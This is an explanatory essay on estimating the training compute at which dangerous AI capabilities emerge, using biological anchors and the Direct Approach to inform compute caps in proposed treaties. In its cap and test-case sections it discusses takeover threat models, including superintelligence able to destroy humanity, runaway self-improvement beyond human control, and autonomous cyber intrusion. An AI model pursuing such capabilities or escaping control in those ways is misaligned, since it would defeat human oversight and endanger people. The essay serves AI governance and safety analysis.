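# Estimating the training compute of dangerous AI capabilities with biological anchors and the Direct Approach

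## Compute caps and the quantity they need estimated

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach are two methods for estimating how much computation it would take to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra set out the first in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Barnett and Besiroglu set out the second in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

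People now also want such estimates for setting compute caps. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a single AI model, and some proposals would have governments agree on one so that nobody trains a dangerous model. The right limit depends on the least computation needed for particular dangerous abilities, some of which fall far short of the ability to transform an economy.

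### Training compute, scaling laws and transformative AI

The systems at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network scores better on some task. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its average prediction error is called the loss.

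Every change costs arithmetic. A single step of it, one addition or one multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP that went into its training. The totals run so high that people write them in powers of ten: 1e24 is 10^24, a one with 24 zeros, and each factor of ten is one order of magnitude. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed and not a total. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, does about 1e15 FLOP/s, so sixteen of them at full speed reach 1e22 FLOP in about a week and 1e24 in two years. For language models Barnett and Besiroglu use the approximation

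training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

by which a model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 1.5 trillion tokens takes 9e23 FLOP.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to this pattern, that relates a model's loss to its size and training data, and therefore to its training compute. A company can train a few small models, fit the curve, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The curve does not directly show what the larger model will be able to do.

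Both methods target transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* follows Cotra in defining this as AI that raises the growth of world output to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Cotra's calculation covers one way to reach that growth, a single trained model whose many copies would together have as much impact as the Industrial Revolution did.

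Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, and she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much compute for each second of work at human speed. From that figure she derives a parameter count, estimates how much experience a model of that size would need, and multiplies the experience by the compute per second. Her largest unknown is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in seconds at human speed, the model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. She varies it from one second to several years, which raises the median requirement from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, an anchor based on the computation in one human upbringing gives a median near 1e28 FLOP, and one based on all the computation in evolution since the first neurons gives about 1e41. All of these figures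 assume the algorithms of 2020.

The Direct Approach uses a scaling law to estimate compute requirements. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if a judge must read a very long stretch of a model's output to reliably tell it from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert at whatever the text accomplishes. The average number of tokens the judge needs is the model's k-performance, which rises as the loss approaches its minimum. Since the scaling law links loss to compute, one can calculate the FLOP at which a model's output would pass for human over, say, the length of a scientific paper. The result is an upper bound on the compute needed, because a model can excel at a task without doing it as a person would (their example is Go). Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines this bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast dates.

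### Why a cap counts arithmetic

A limit on dangerous abilities would be a more natural rule than a limit on compute, since the abilities are what people fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would prefer that rule too. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI settled for a limit on FLOP because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay from the Future of Life Institute, adds that once someone has spent a fortune on a system, there is heavy pressure to use it and a temptation for others to steal it.

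Developers can, by contrast, calculate the compute of a training run in FLOP before starting it, so they need not exceed a cap by accident. Outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. The chips are also hard to get. Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium and notes that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of them. Treaties have long set numerical limits for similar reasons. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which left little room for dispute about what counted as a large bomb.

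The drawback is that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. MIRI concedes that better data and algorithms can make a model more capable with fewer FLOP, and that the effect of compute spent after the main training, or while the model is running, is poorly understood. Scaling laws do not solve this, because they predict loss, which has no practical meaning until it is tied to a real ability. MIRI says this could be attempted with Barnett and Besiroglu's indistinguishability argument or by correlating compute with test scores, though the correlation helps only if the tests resemble real use. Scaling laws also hold algorithms and data fixed, while in practice both keep improving.

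### Two proposed caps

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty targets artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP. For runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 1e22 FLOP need no approval. The treaty separately limits further training of models that predate it to 1e23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 1e24 FLOP in mid-2025, and many of them can be downloaded by the public. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can stop people from altering them heavily.

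MIRI chose 1e24 FLOP mostly out of caution. It states that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher, or anything else of comparable danger. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It therefore set the limit a little below the training compute of existing models that it judged not yet dangerous in the relevant sense: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5e24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

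Part of that margin allows for algorithmic progress. MIRI expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, a run of 1e24 FLOP at the treaty's start would achieve what took 3e24 to 9e24 FLOP at the time of drafting, which is again the DeepSeek-R1 range. MIRI describes the ban level as a gamble that 1e24 FLOP, with the algorithms available before the treaty, is too little for superintelligence. The monitoring level is a second gamble, that no secret research will make 1e22 FLOP enough.

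A lower limit is harder to police, since a run of 1e26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than a run of 1e24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI gave this difficulty little weight, but it did want its 1e22 FLOP threshold to be high enough that a hobbyist would not exceed it by mistake.

The policy chapter of Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard limit a thousand times larger, 1e27 FLOP for all the computation behind any AI output. It also proposes a limit of 1e20 FLOP/s on how fast a system may run, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report anything above 1e25 FLOP or 1e18 FLOP/s. The caps are a backstop against runaway self-improvement that takes AI far beyond human control. Aguirre grants that a cap probably won't prevent systems capable of acute harm unless it is quite low, and he leaves those systems to liability law and licensing. He gives little argument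 for the 1e27 figure. He notes in a footnote that it exceeded the compute used for any system then in existence, and that a larger or smaller number might prove right as people learn how capability grows with compute.

The two proposals have much the same aim, but their caps differ by three orders of magnitude. Both set the cap relative to the training compute of existing models, MIRI just below it and Aguirre above it, with room for larger models. Neither had an estimate of how much training compute would make a model dangerous, so they had no common basis for choosing a figure.

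The two proposals also count compute differently. Aguirre includes every computation that influenced the model, so if a small model learned from a large model's answers, its total includes the large model's training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that optimises an AI's parameters, which appears to exclude the large model's training. The small model could therefore fall well under their cap even though all of the large model's training compute counts towards Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues count operations in the number format actually used or as the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

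### Danger-onset compute

The number missing from both proposals is the danger-onset compute: the least training compute with which someone could produce a stated dangerous capability, given stated algorithms and stated effort after training. In symbols, for a capability K,

C\*(K; A, E, U) is the smallest C such that some training run of C FLOP, using algorithms and data A and followed by effort E, yields a model with which users U achieve K.

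Each letter can move the answer, and an estimate that leaves one of them blank does not yet refer to anything definite.

The definition of K has to specify a task, a setting and a success rate. "Can hack" is too vague, but "gains full control of a network of this kind in at least half its attempts" is specific enough.

A covers the training methods and the data. Because methods improve, an estimate of the training compute at which dangerous capabilities appear needs a date.

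E covers what people do with a model after its main training: further training on the task, software tools, carefully written instructions, repeated attempts, and long running times. Anyone quoting an estimate has to state whether C or E includes the FLOP used in further training. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit for those FLOP, and Aguirre adds them to the total.

U covers the people involved, their skills, their money and any other help they can get. A model might make a big difference to an undergraduate but none to a professor of virology, or the reverse.

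A compute cap has to be based on the least training compute that can produce a dangerous ability. The first model to show that ability probably used more, because its developers wanted a good general product and were not trying to build a weapon with as little compute as possible. Someone determined to stay under a cap would try to do that, and might train a narrow model that does nothing else. A cap meant to prevent several dangerous abilities has to be below the smallest amount of compute that any of them requires, with a margin for more efficient algorithms in later years.

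### Four test cases

AI developers have written definitions of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards when met. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. These definitions supply much, but not all, of what K and U require.

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The threshold specifies the user's background but not how much help is "significant" or what that help is compared with. The quantity to estimate is uplift, meaning how much the AI raises a person's chance of success above what it would be with other available help, such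 as search engines, textbooks and older chatbots.

Anthropic defines a second, harder biological threshold more exactly. At this threshold, the AI can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. Both thresholds concern biological weapons, but their K and U differ so much that there is no reason for their danger-onset values to coincide.

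The nearest official definition of **breaking into a defended company network unaided** is the "Critical" level in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches it if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. There is almost nothing to specify in U, because the human only names the target. Most of the detail has to go into K: how well defended the network is, whether anyone is watching it, what access the attacker starts with, and how much the attempt may cost.

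OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The announcement also illustrates MIRI's argument about timing. OpenAI based its conclusion on a few days of tests on a model that already existed, and the tests could not exclude the capability and did not measure it.

**Automating AI research.** Anthropic counts this threshold as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, AI progress runs at double its former rate, or the company expects it to, and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the cause. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a year at the doubled rate brings two years' progress, an 81-fold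 gain. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026, less than six weeks after the policy's third version took effect, because readers had found it unclear.

The replacement test fits the definition of danger-onset compute well enough, but the doubling test fits it badly because a company's pace of progress depends on its chips, staff and management as well as on the model. The "user" is then an entire company, and the same model might double progress at one firm and not at another. Unlike a weapon, a model that can do AI research can also find better algorithms, which lowers the danger-onset compute of every other capability. Scher and colleagues therefore want their treaty to stop development before AI reaches this point.

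A **specialised biological design model** is a network that learns from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and proposes new sequences with a desired property. It cannot hold a conversation, order supplies or plan a project, and the people most likely to use it already run a laboratory. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers design, testing, formulation and dissemination, and a design model does only the design. Since it has far less to learn than a general model, its danger-onset compute could be far lower.

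The cap proposals handle this case awkwardly. Aguirre directs his strictest liability at systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable. A design model is neither general nor autonomous, but he suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The draft treaty lets its technical body make exceptions for medical technology, including supervised runs above 1e24 FLOP. Some of the models that qualify are likely to be the ones at issue here, because the ability to design a useful biological agent overlaps with the ability to design a harmful one.

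### How the four cases differ from transformative AI

| Target | Breadth | Level relative to people | Helps or replaces | Where success would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Most paid work | At least that of the workers it replaces | Replaces | World growth statistics |
| Novice and biological weapon | One project with several practical stages | Can be below the best specialists | Helps | A controlled trial, or an attack |
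| Defended company network | One profession | A skilled team of attackers | Replaces | A test network; real intruders hide |
| AI research | One profession that draws on many skills | A top research team | Replaces | The pace of progress inside a company |
| Biological design model | One step in a project | Possibly beyond any person | Helps specialists | Laboratory work |

The most obvious difference is breadth, which suggests that a dangerous capability should need less compute than transformative AI. It is hard to estimate how much less with the biological anchors model, because the choice of target barely affects the calculation. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. If so, changing the target from "transforms the economy" to "breaks into a company network" could leave the FLOP estimate unchanged. Retargeting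 the model, which means keeping its structure while changing the capability whose compute it estimates, therefore requires changing particular parameters and justifying each change.

The level of skill matters because both methods measure AI against people. Biological anchors uses the human brain for the comparison, and the Direct Approach uses human writing. This is reasonable when the aim is to match a professional, but less so when a model coaches a beginner, who may need only competent advice at the two or three steps where beginners fail and can do the rest unaided. The required level then depends on the beginner's weakest skill as much as on the model's best one.

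Nobody could overlook the 25% annual growth in world output that would mark transformative AI. Since this has not happened, Cotra, and Barnett and Besiroglu, lower the probability that the compute levels past training runs had already reached are enough for transformative AI. The same inference is much weaker for a biological weapon, because the absence of an attack may mean that models cannot help, that nobody with a model has tried, or that the developer's safeguards held. Researchers also cannot settle the matter by having volunteers build the weapon.

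Automating AI research is the capability closest to the original target, transformative AI. It requires a model that fully replaces highly skilled people in work that can run for months, and Anthropic's doubling test has the same form as Cotra's definition, a multiple of a normal rate of progress. The two capabilities differ mainly in breadth, since AI research happens almost entirely on computers, while transformative AI might also have to handle work in factories, in hospitals and on building sites. The biological design model is farthest from the original target, because a network trained only on protein sequences has no human counterpart whose brain or prose could serve as a comparison.

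## How the biological anchors model produces a compute estimate

Four of the six anchors in Cotra's model go through one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute a model uses for each second of work at human speed, which Cotra calls a subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so F × H is the compute needed for one useful learning signal. K·P^α is the number of learning signals needed to train a network with P parameters, where the constants K and α describe how that number grows with P. The other two anchors, lifetime and evolution, estimate total compute without the formula.

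Subjective seconds make it possible to compare machines that run at different speeds. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's example of a model that does 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads about 1,000 times as fast, so its F (FLOP per subjective second) is the same as the brain's.

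### Computation per second

The value of F is based on work by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith concluded that, more likely than not, 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

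One of his methods counts signals between neurons. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second. That comes to roughly 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, reproducing the whole brain's signals takes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and 1e15 is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Another method starts with an existing program that approximates what one part of the brain does, such as the retina, and scales the program's compute up to the size of the whole brain. The result varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the program chosen.

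The 1e21 figure is based on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7e21 bits a second. Carlsmith thought it likely that a brain erases at least a few bits for each FLOP's worth of useful work. The signal count is more informative, but it depends on the assumption that synaptic traffic is most of what matters. If a good deal of the brain's computing happens inside cells, 1e15 is too low.

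Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's figure by ten. She drew on a brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra counts a brain's FLOP/s as part of operation rather than manufacture, so she chose a mild penalty. In AXRP's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she described the model she had in mind as general enough to transform the economy, though not necessarily a full artificial general intelligence. She still based the model's F on the whole brain.

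### Parameters and learning signals

Cotra gets P from F by looking at how existing networks use their parameters. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes a piece of input. She expects a model working at human speed to do this between 0.1 and 10 times a second. People speak and read a few words a second, and a fighter pilot reacts in about a tenth of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra settles on about 3e14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. She leans towards the low side because a network with fewer parameters needs less data, which gives researchers a reason to keep networks small.

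The ratio comes from observing ordinary networks and could easily be wrong for others. Cotra mentions Google's GShard, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each input. By contrast, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters.

In Cotra's worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of learning signals by 1.74. For a network the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, these constants give about 1.7e12 learning signals, or about ten per parameter.

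Measurements of α vary. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks of many sizes to play video games and label handwritten digits, and measured how the best model size grows with the compute budget. If the best size grows as compute to the power a, and compute is proportional to size times experience, then experience grows as size to the power (1 − a)/a, so α = (1 − a)/a. Their values of a ran from about 0.40 to 0.80, which gives an α between about 0.25 and 1.5. For language models, they cite an early measurement of a = 0.73 and a later, more careful one of a = 0.50. These imply α values of 0.37 and 1, on either side of Cotra's 0.8.

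The effect of raising α from 0.8 to 1 depends on whether K changes too. If K stays fixed, the result is about 800 times larger for a network of 3e14 parameters. But K has to fall for the formula to still fit the networks that people have trained. If the curve must pass through the point for GPT-3's size given above, the result is only about four times larger. In the discussion under *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a reader calculated that the data requirement would be about 1e7 with an exponent of 0.3 and about 1e24 with an exponent of 1.6. The post's author still gave better than even odds to an exponent of 1, and criticized the multiplier for horizon length instead.

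Doubling that multiplier, H, doubles the training compute. Cotra's intuition is that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of a video game would double the compute needed to learn to play it. Hilton and colleagues tested something close to this with the digit-labelling task. Each correct label earned an immediate reward, but the researchers made the learning algorithm spread the credit over a window of actions, typically between 1 and 256 steps long, so that it had to find the useful signal among more noise. Longer windows mostly changed the coefficient relating model size to compute and had little effect on the exponent. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* presents this as some support for Cotra's neural network anchors, but the support is modest because her long-horizon case needs the same pattern to hold at about 30 million subjective seconds.

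### A calculation from central values

Cotra's short-horizon case has a median H of about 32 subjective seconds. With the central values for everything else, the calculation is:

- learning signals needed: 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14
- cost of each signal: 1e16 × 32 ≈ 3.2e17 FLOP
- training compute: 6.5e14 × 3.2e17 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

Cotra reports a median of about 1e31 for this case, some twenty times less. The constants themselves do not seem to be the problem, because they reproduce her own example, a network about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that learns new video games as quickly as a person. That network has an F of 1e11, 3e9 parameters and a horizon of one hour, and the formula gives her answer of 2e25 FLOP. (Her printed working has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, which would give 4e26.)

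Rounding seems to explain part of the gap. The three neural network cases differ only in H, which rises a thousandfold from each to the next, so their medians should also rise about a thousandfold. Cotra's reported medians (1e31, 3e34 and 1e38) rise by more than that, while those in Epoch AI's summary (1e32, 3e34 and 1e37) rise by less. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would fit the formula and could be rounded to either set. All three would still be about a seventh of the product of the central values.

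Cotra gives no reason for this remaining difference where she reports the medians. She multiplied whole probability distributions, and if some of them are skewed, the median of the product can differ from the product of the central values. The genome anchor also comes out low, by a factor of about eleven. Its parameter count is tiny, so a different α would have changed it much less than the others. The likelier cause is a typical K or F below the values quoted here. The model's central estimates are therefore uncertain by about an order of magnitude, even if one accepts its assumptions. Cotra's post releasing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, describes the numbers as "very much in flux".

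H affects the estimate most, because its range covers nine orders of magnitude. F raises training compute both directly and through P, because a model that does more computation per second also has more parameters to train. If F rises tenfold and P rises with it, training compute goes up by a factor of about 63.

### Six accounts of what has to be learned

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median FLOP | Weight |
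|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Formula, H from 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
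| More than any of these | | | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. The table follows Cotra's text.

**Lifetime.** A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. If machines learned as efficiently as children, training would take roughly that much compute. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, partly because networks learn less efficiently. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with knowledge that a network must learn, such as a rough grasp of faces and of how objects move. The resulting median is 1e27 FLOP, and a correction for compute levels that developers had already reached raises it to 1e28 FLOP.

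Cotra sees two ways the lifetime anchor could be right, but thinks both unlikely. A transformative model might be thousands of times smaller than a brain and learn from feedback every few seconds, or a large model might need far less data than any trend suggests. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* argues that she underrates the possibility that the anchor is right. If researchers worked out how the brain learns and built a system on the same principles, the amount of data today's networks need would be a poor guide to how much that system would need.

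The **short-horizon** hypothesis assumes that a brain-sized network learns the way language models do, from dense and immediate feedback. Cotra thought in 2020 that such training could already automate more than 5% of human work, the work done in short, repetitive chunks, such as customer service calls and routine code. For transformative AI to require this little compute, predicting what comes next would have to teach a network most of what it needs, with only a little further training for each job. Several researchers told her they found that plausible.

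Cotra's default argument instead favors a long horizon. A model that transforms the economy on its own would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person. The standard training procedure is far less efficient and had not improved much in decades, so she expects researchers to use it to find a model with a better learning process inside it, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced the human ability to learn by selecting among animals that lived for months or years before reproducing, and it may take similarly long experience to tell which of two models learns better. On this view, H is about a year, and the network needs hundreds of trillions of year-long trials.

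Cotra favours the **medium horizon**, which is a compromise. She suspects that the natural horizon is months or longer but that researchers can shorten it. People can judge a step without waiting for the final outcome, long decisions break down into short pieces of reasoning, and habits learned on short tasks sometimes carry over to long ones.

How far those shortcuts reduce H depends on how the training examples are divided among horizons. Suppose the possible horizons are powers of ten from 1 second to a billion seconds, and that a share q of the examples goes to the shortest, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on, with the longest getting whatever is left. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew the right value of q, or whether this was the right way to model the mix, and Cotra found that disagreement about the mix explained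 much of the disagreement about dates.

**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution searched for a compact recipe for growing brains. If researchers could do the same, they would still need trials lasting years, but they would have under a billion parameters to set instead of 300 trillion. Cotra doubts that anyone could design such a system soon. Each parameter would have to control more than ten million operations a second, compared with at most about a thousand in an ordinary network, and nobody knows whether existing training methods would work on it. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if genome size determined the cost of training, a mouse-like system that learns video games would have cost under $3 million to train in 2020. Nobody had trained one, which Cotra counts as evidence against the anchor.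 She prefers another interpretation, in which the genome's size indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon.

**Evolution.** The last anchor assumes that researchers have invented nothing much better than natural selection. Nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 1e4 FLOP/s, and that 1e21 of them were alive at once. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1e41 FLOP. She says she gave this estimate less thought than any of the others.

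*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment. Evolution already had a world to work in, but anyone repeating it on computers would have to simulate one. Cotra replies that running an agent that plays a video game takes about as much computation as running the game, and that she sees no reason for the environment's share to grow. That is reasonable for games, but the share might be larger for a world rich enough to select for general intelligence.

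Cotra presents the weights as judgements. She started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most compute, and gave a 90% probability that this amount or less would suffice. Her reason was that existing networks already recognised objects and controlled movement using a tiny fraction of the computation evolution had used to produce those abilities. By her figures, the AlphaStar run, at about 1e23 FLOP, amounts to less than a second of evolutionary history. Natural selection is also inefficient, because population sizes reflect how much food there is and many deaths are bad luck. She gave an 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon case or less would suffice, and divided the rest by how plausible she found each account. She could see how someone might put the 80% closer to a third.

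Each weight is the probability that its anchor describes the least compute that would work with 2020 methods. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon weight brings the total to 50%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore near 3e34 FLOP, but this is approximate because the anchors overlap.

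### Whether biology constrains artificial designs

The method is useful only if we can learn about machines from facts about brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks we can learn almost nothing this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* compares his view with Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner, and made his case in a long essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021).

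Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so knowing how much one uses does not reveal how much the other needs. He also sees no reason to think the brain is close to the most efficient design possible, and notes that its neurons are hundreds of thousands of times further from the physical limits of energy efficiency than the molecular machinery that powers cells. In his view, a designer who understood intelligence could build it with much less compute, but without that understanding no amount would guarantee success.

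Yudkowsky adds that earlier forecasters used the same approach with different quantities. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared computers with a single brain in 1988 and predicted human-level machines between 2010 and 2020. Others counted the computation in evolution. Each choice seemed natural given the methods of its day but would have looked arbitrary to someone using later methods. Yudkowsky expected the first successful system to depend on ideas nobody had yet had, in which case its F, P and H might not be usefully defined.

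The main reply is that the model doesn't need to describe the system people eventually build. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method valuable. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's work. On his reading, Cotra describes one expensive, brute-force route to transformative AI. By the time that route is affordable, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new idea of the kind Yudkowsky predicts would make transformative AI arrive earlier, which is consistent with treating the model's date as a soft upper bound.

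Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if the brute-force route would work, and he suggested that it would not. He guessed that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would stop improving somewhere around the level people then imagined for GPT-4. That guess has held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that progress since 2020 came largely from more compute, that the scaling laws mostly held, and that no new paradigm arrived. Developers did change their methods, chiefly by having models reason longer before answering, but the retrospective does not count that as the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was still closer on dates. Cotra's were too late, which the retrospective attributes mainly to her forecast of algorithmic progress.

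The success of scaling supports the brute-force part of Cotra's argument more than the biological part, because one can believe that more compute makes better models without comparing them to brains. The brain figure adds a guess at how far along the scaling curve a given ability lies, and the evidence for that guess is thinner. Cotra notes that her framework puts the models of 2020 somewhat above bees and well below mice. She finds this not obviously wrong, but few people would know how to compare a language model with a bee. The retrospective judges that her anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. The anchors also cover so wide a range that many outcomes would have been consistent with them. Epoch AI's *Direct approach* likewise objects to the spread of the results, and to the number of free variables.

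Karnofsky's defence is also less useful for setting a compute cap than for forecasting a date. An upper bound on the compute needed helps a forecaster, but a cap depends on the least compute that would suffice, and a better design than the brain's could lower that amount below even the smallest anchor.

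## Scaling the brain estimate down to a narrower skill

One could adapt Cotra's model to a skill narrower than running the whole economy in three fairly obvious ways, by replacing the human brain with a smaller one, counting only the years an expert spends learning the skill, or subtracting some amount from the estimate for full automation. Cotra tried using a smaller brain, for a harmless skill.

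### A brain between a bee's and a mouse's

In 2020 no network could learn an unfamiliar video game about as fast as a person, and Cotra wanted to see whether her framework could explain that. She started from the mouse brain, because mice clearly learn complicated new behaviour and the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. A mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses, which she converts to about 1e12 FLOP/s. She guessed that a game-learning network would need at least a tenth of that, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, along with 3e9 parameters. People take a few hours to get good at a new game, and she set the horizon at one hour.

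With those values the formula gives:

- learning signals needed: 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e10
- cost of each signal: 3,600 × 1e11 = 3.6e14 FLOP
- training compute: 6.5e10 × 3.6e14 ≈ 2.3e25 FLOP

The practice adds up to about seven million years. The training run would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. Hardly anyone would pay that for a program that learns games, so Cotra was not surprised that no such program existed.

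If learning new games were a dangerous ability, treaty writers would need this kind of estimate to set a compute cap. MIRI's cap of 1e24 FLOP would rule it out by a factor of twenty, while Aguirre's cap of 1e27 FLOP would allow it.

The margin depends heavily on the choice of brain, though. For the game player, Cotra used only a tenth of a mouse brain and left out the tenfold penalty she applied to the transformative model. Using a full mouse brain with the penalty would give an F of 1e13 and raise the estimate four-thousandfold, to 9e28 FLOP. Both choices are defensible. Her "at least" is appropriate when looking for the smallest sufficient amount, but it is based on a hunch about mice.

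### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The estimate can now be checked against a test released six years later. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of reasoning tests created by the researcher François Chollet, released a set of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by acting. The score on each level compares the number of actions taken with the number a typical person needed (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so a program that finishes a level after many wasted actions scores badly. This is close to Cotra's criterion, which was learning a game as quickly as a person.

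The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at release and only 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

The March failure seems at first to count against Cotra's figure. The leading models that month had very probably used more than 2e25 FLOP, with better algorithms than those of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, her figure would have fallen to about 3e22 FLOP by 2026, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. By that reasoning, her figure was too low by at least a couple of orders of magnitude.

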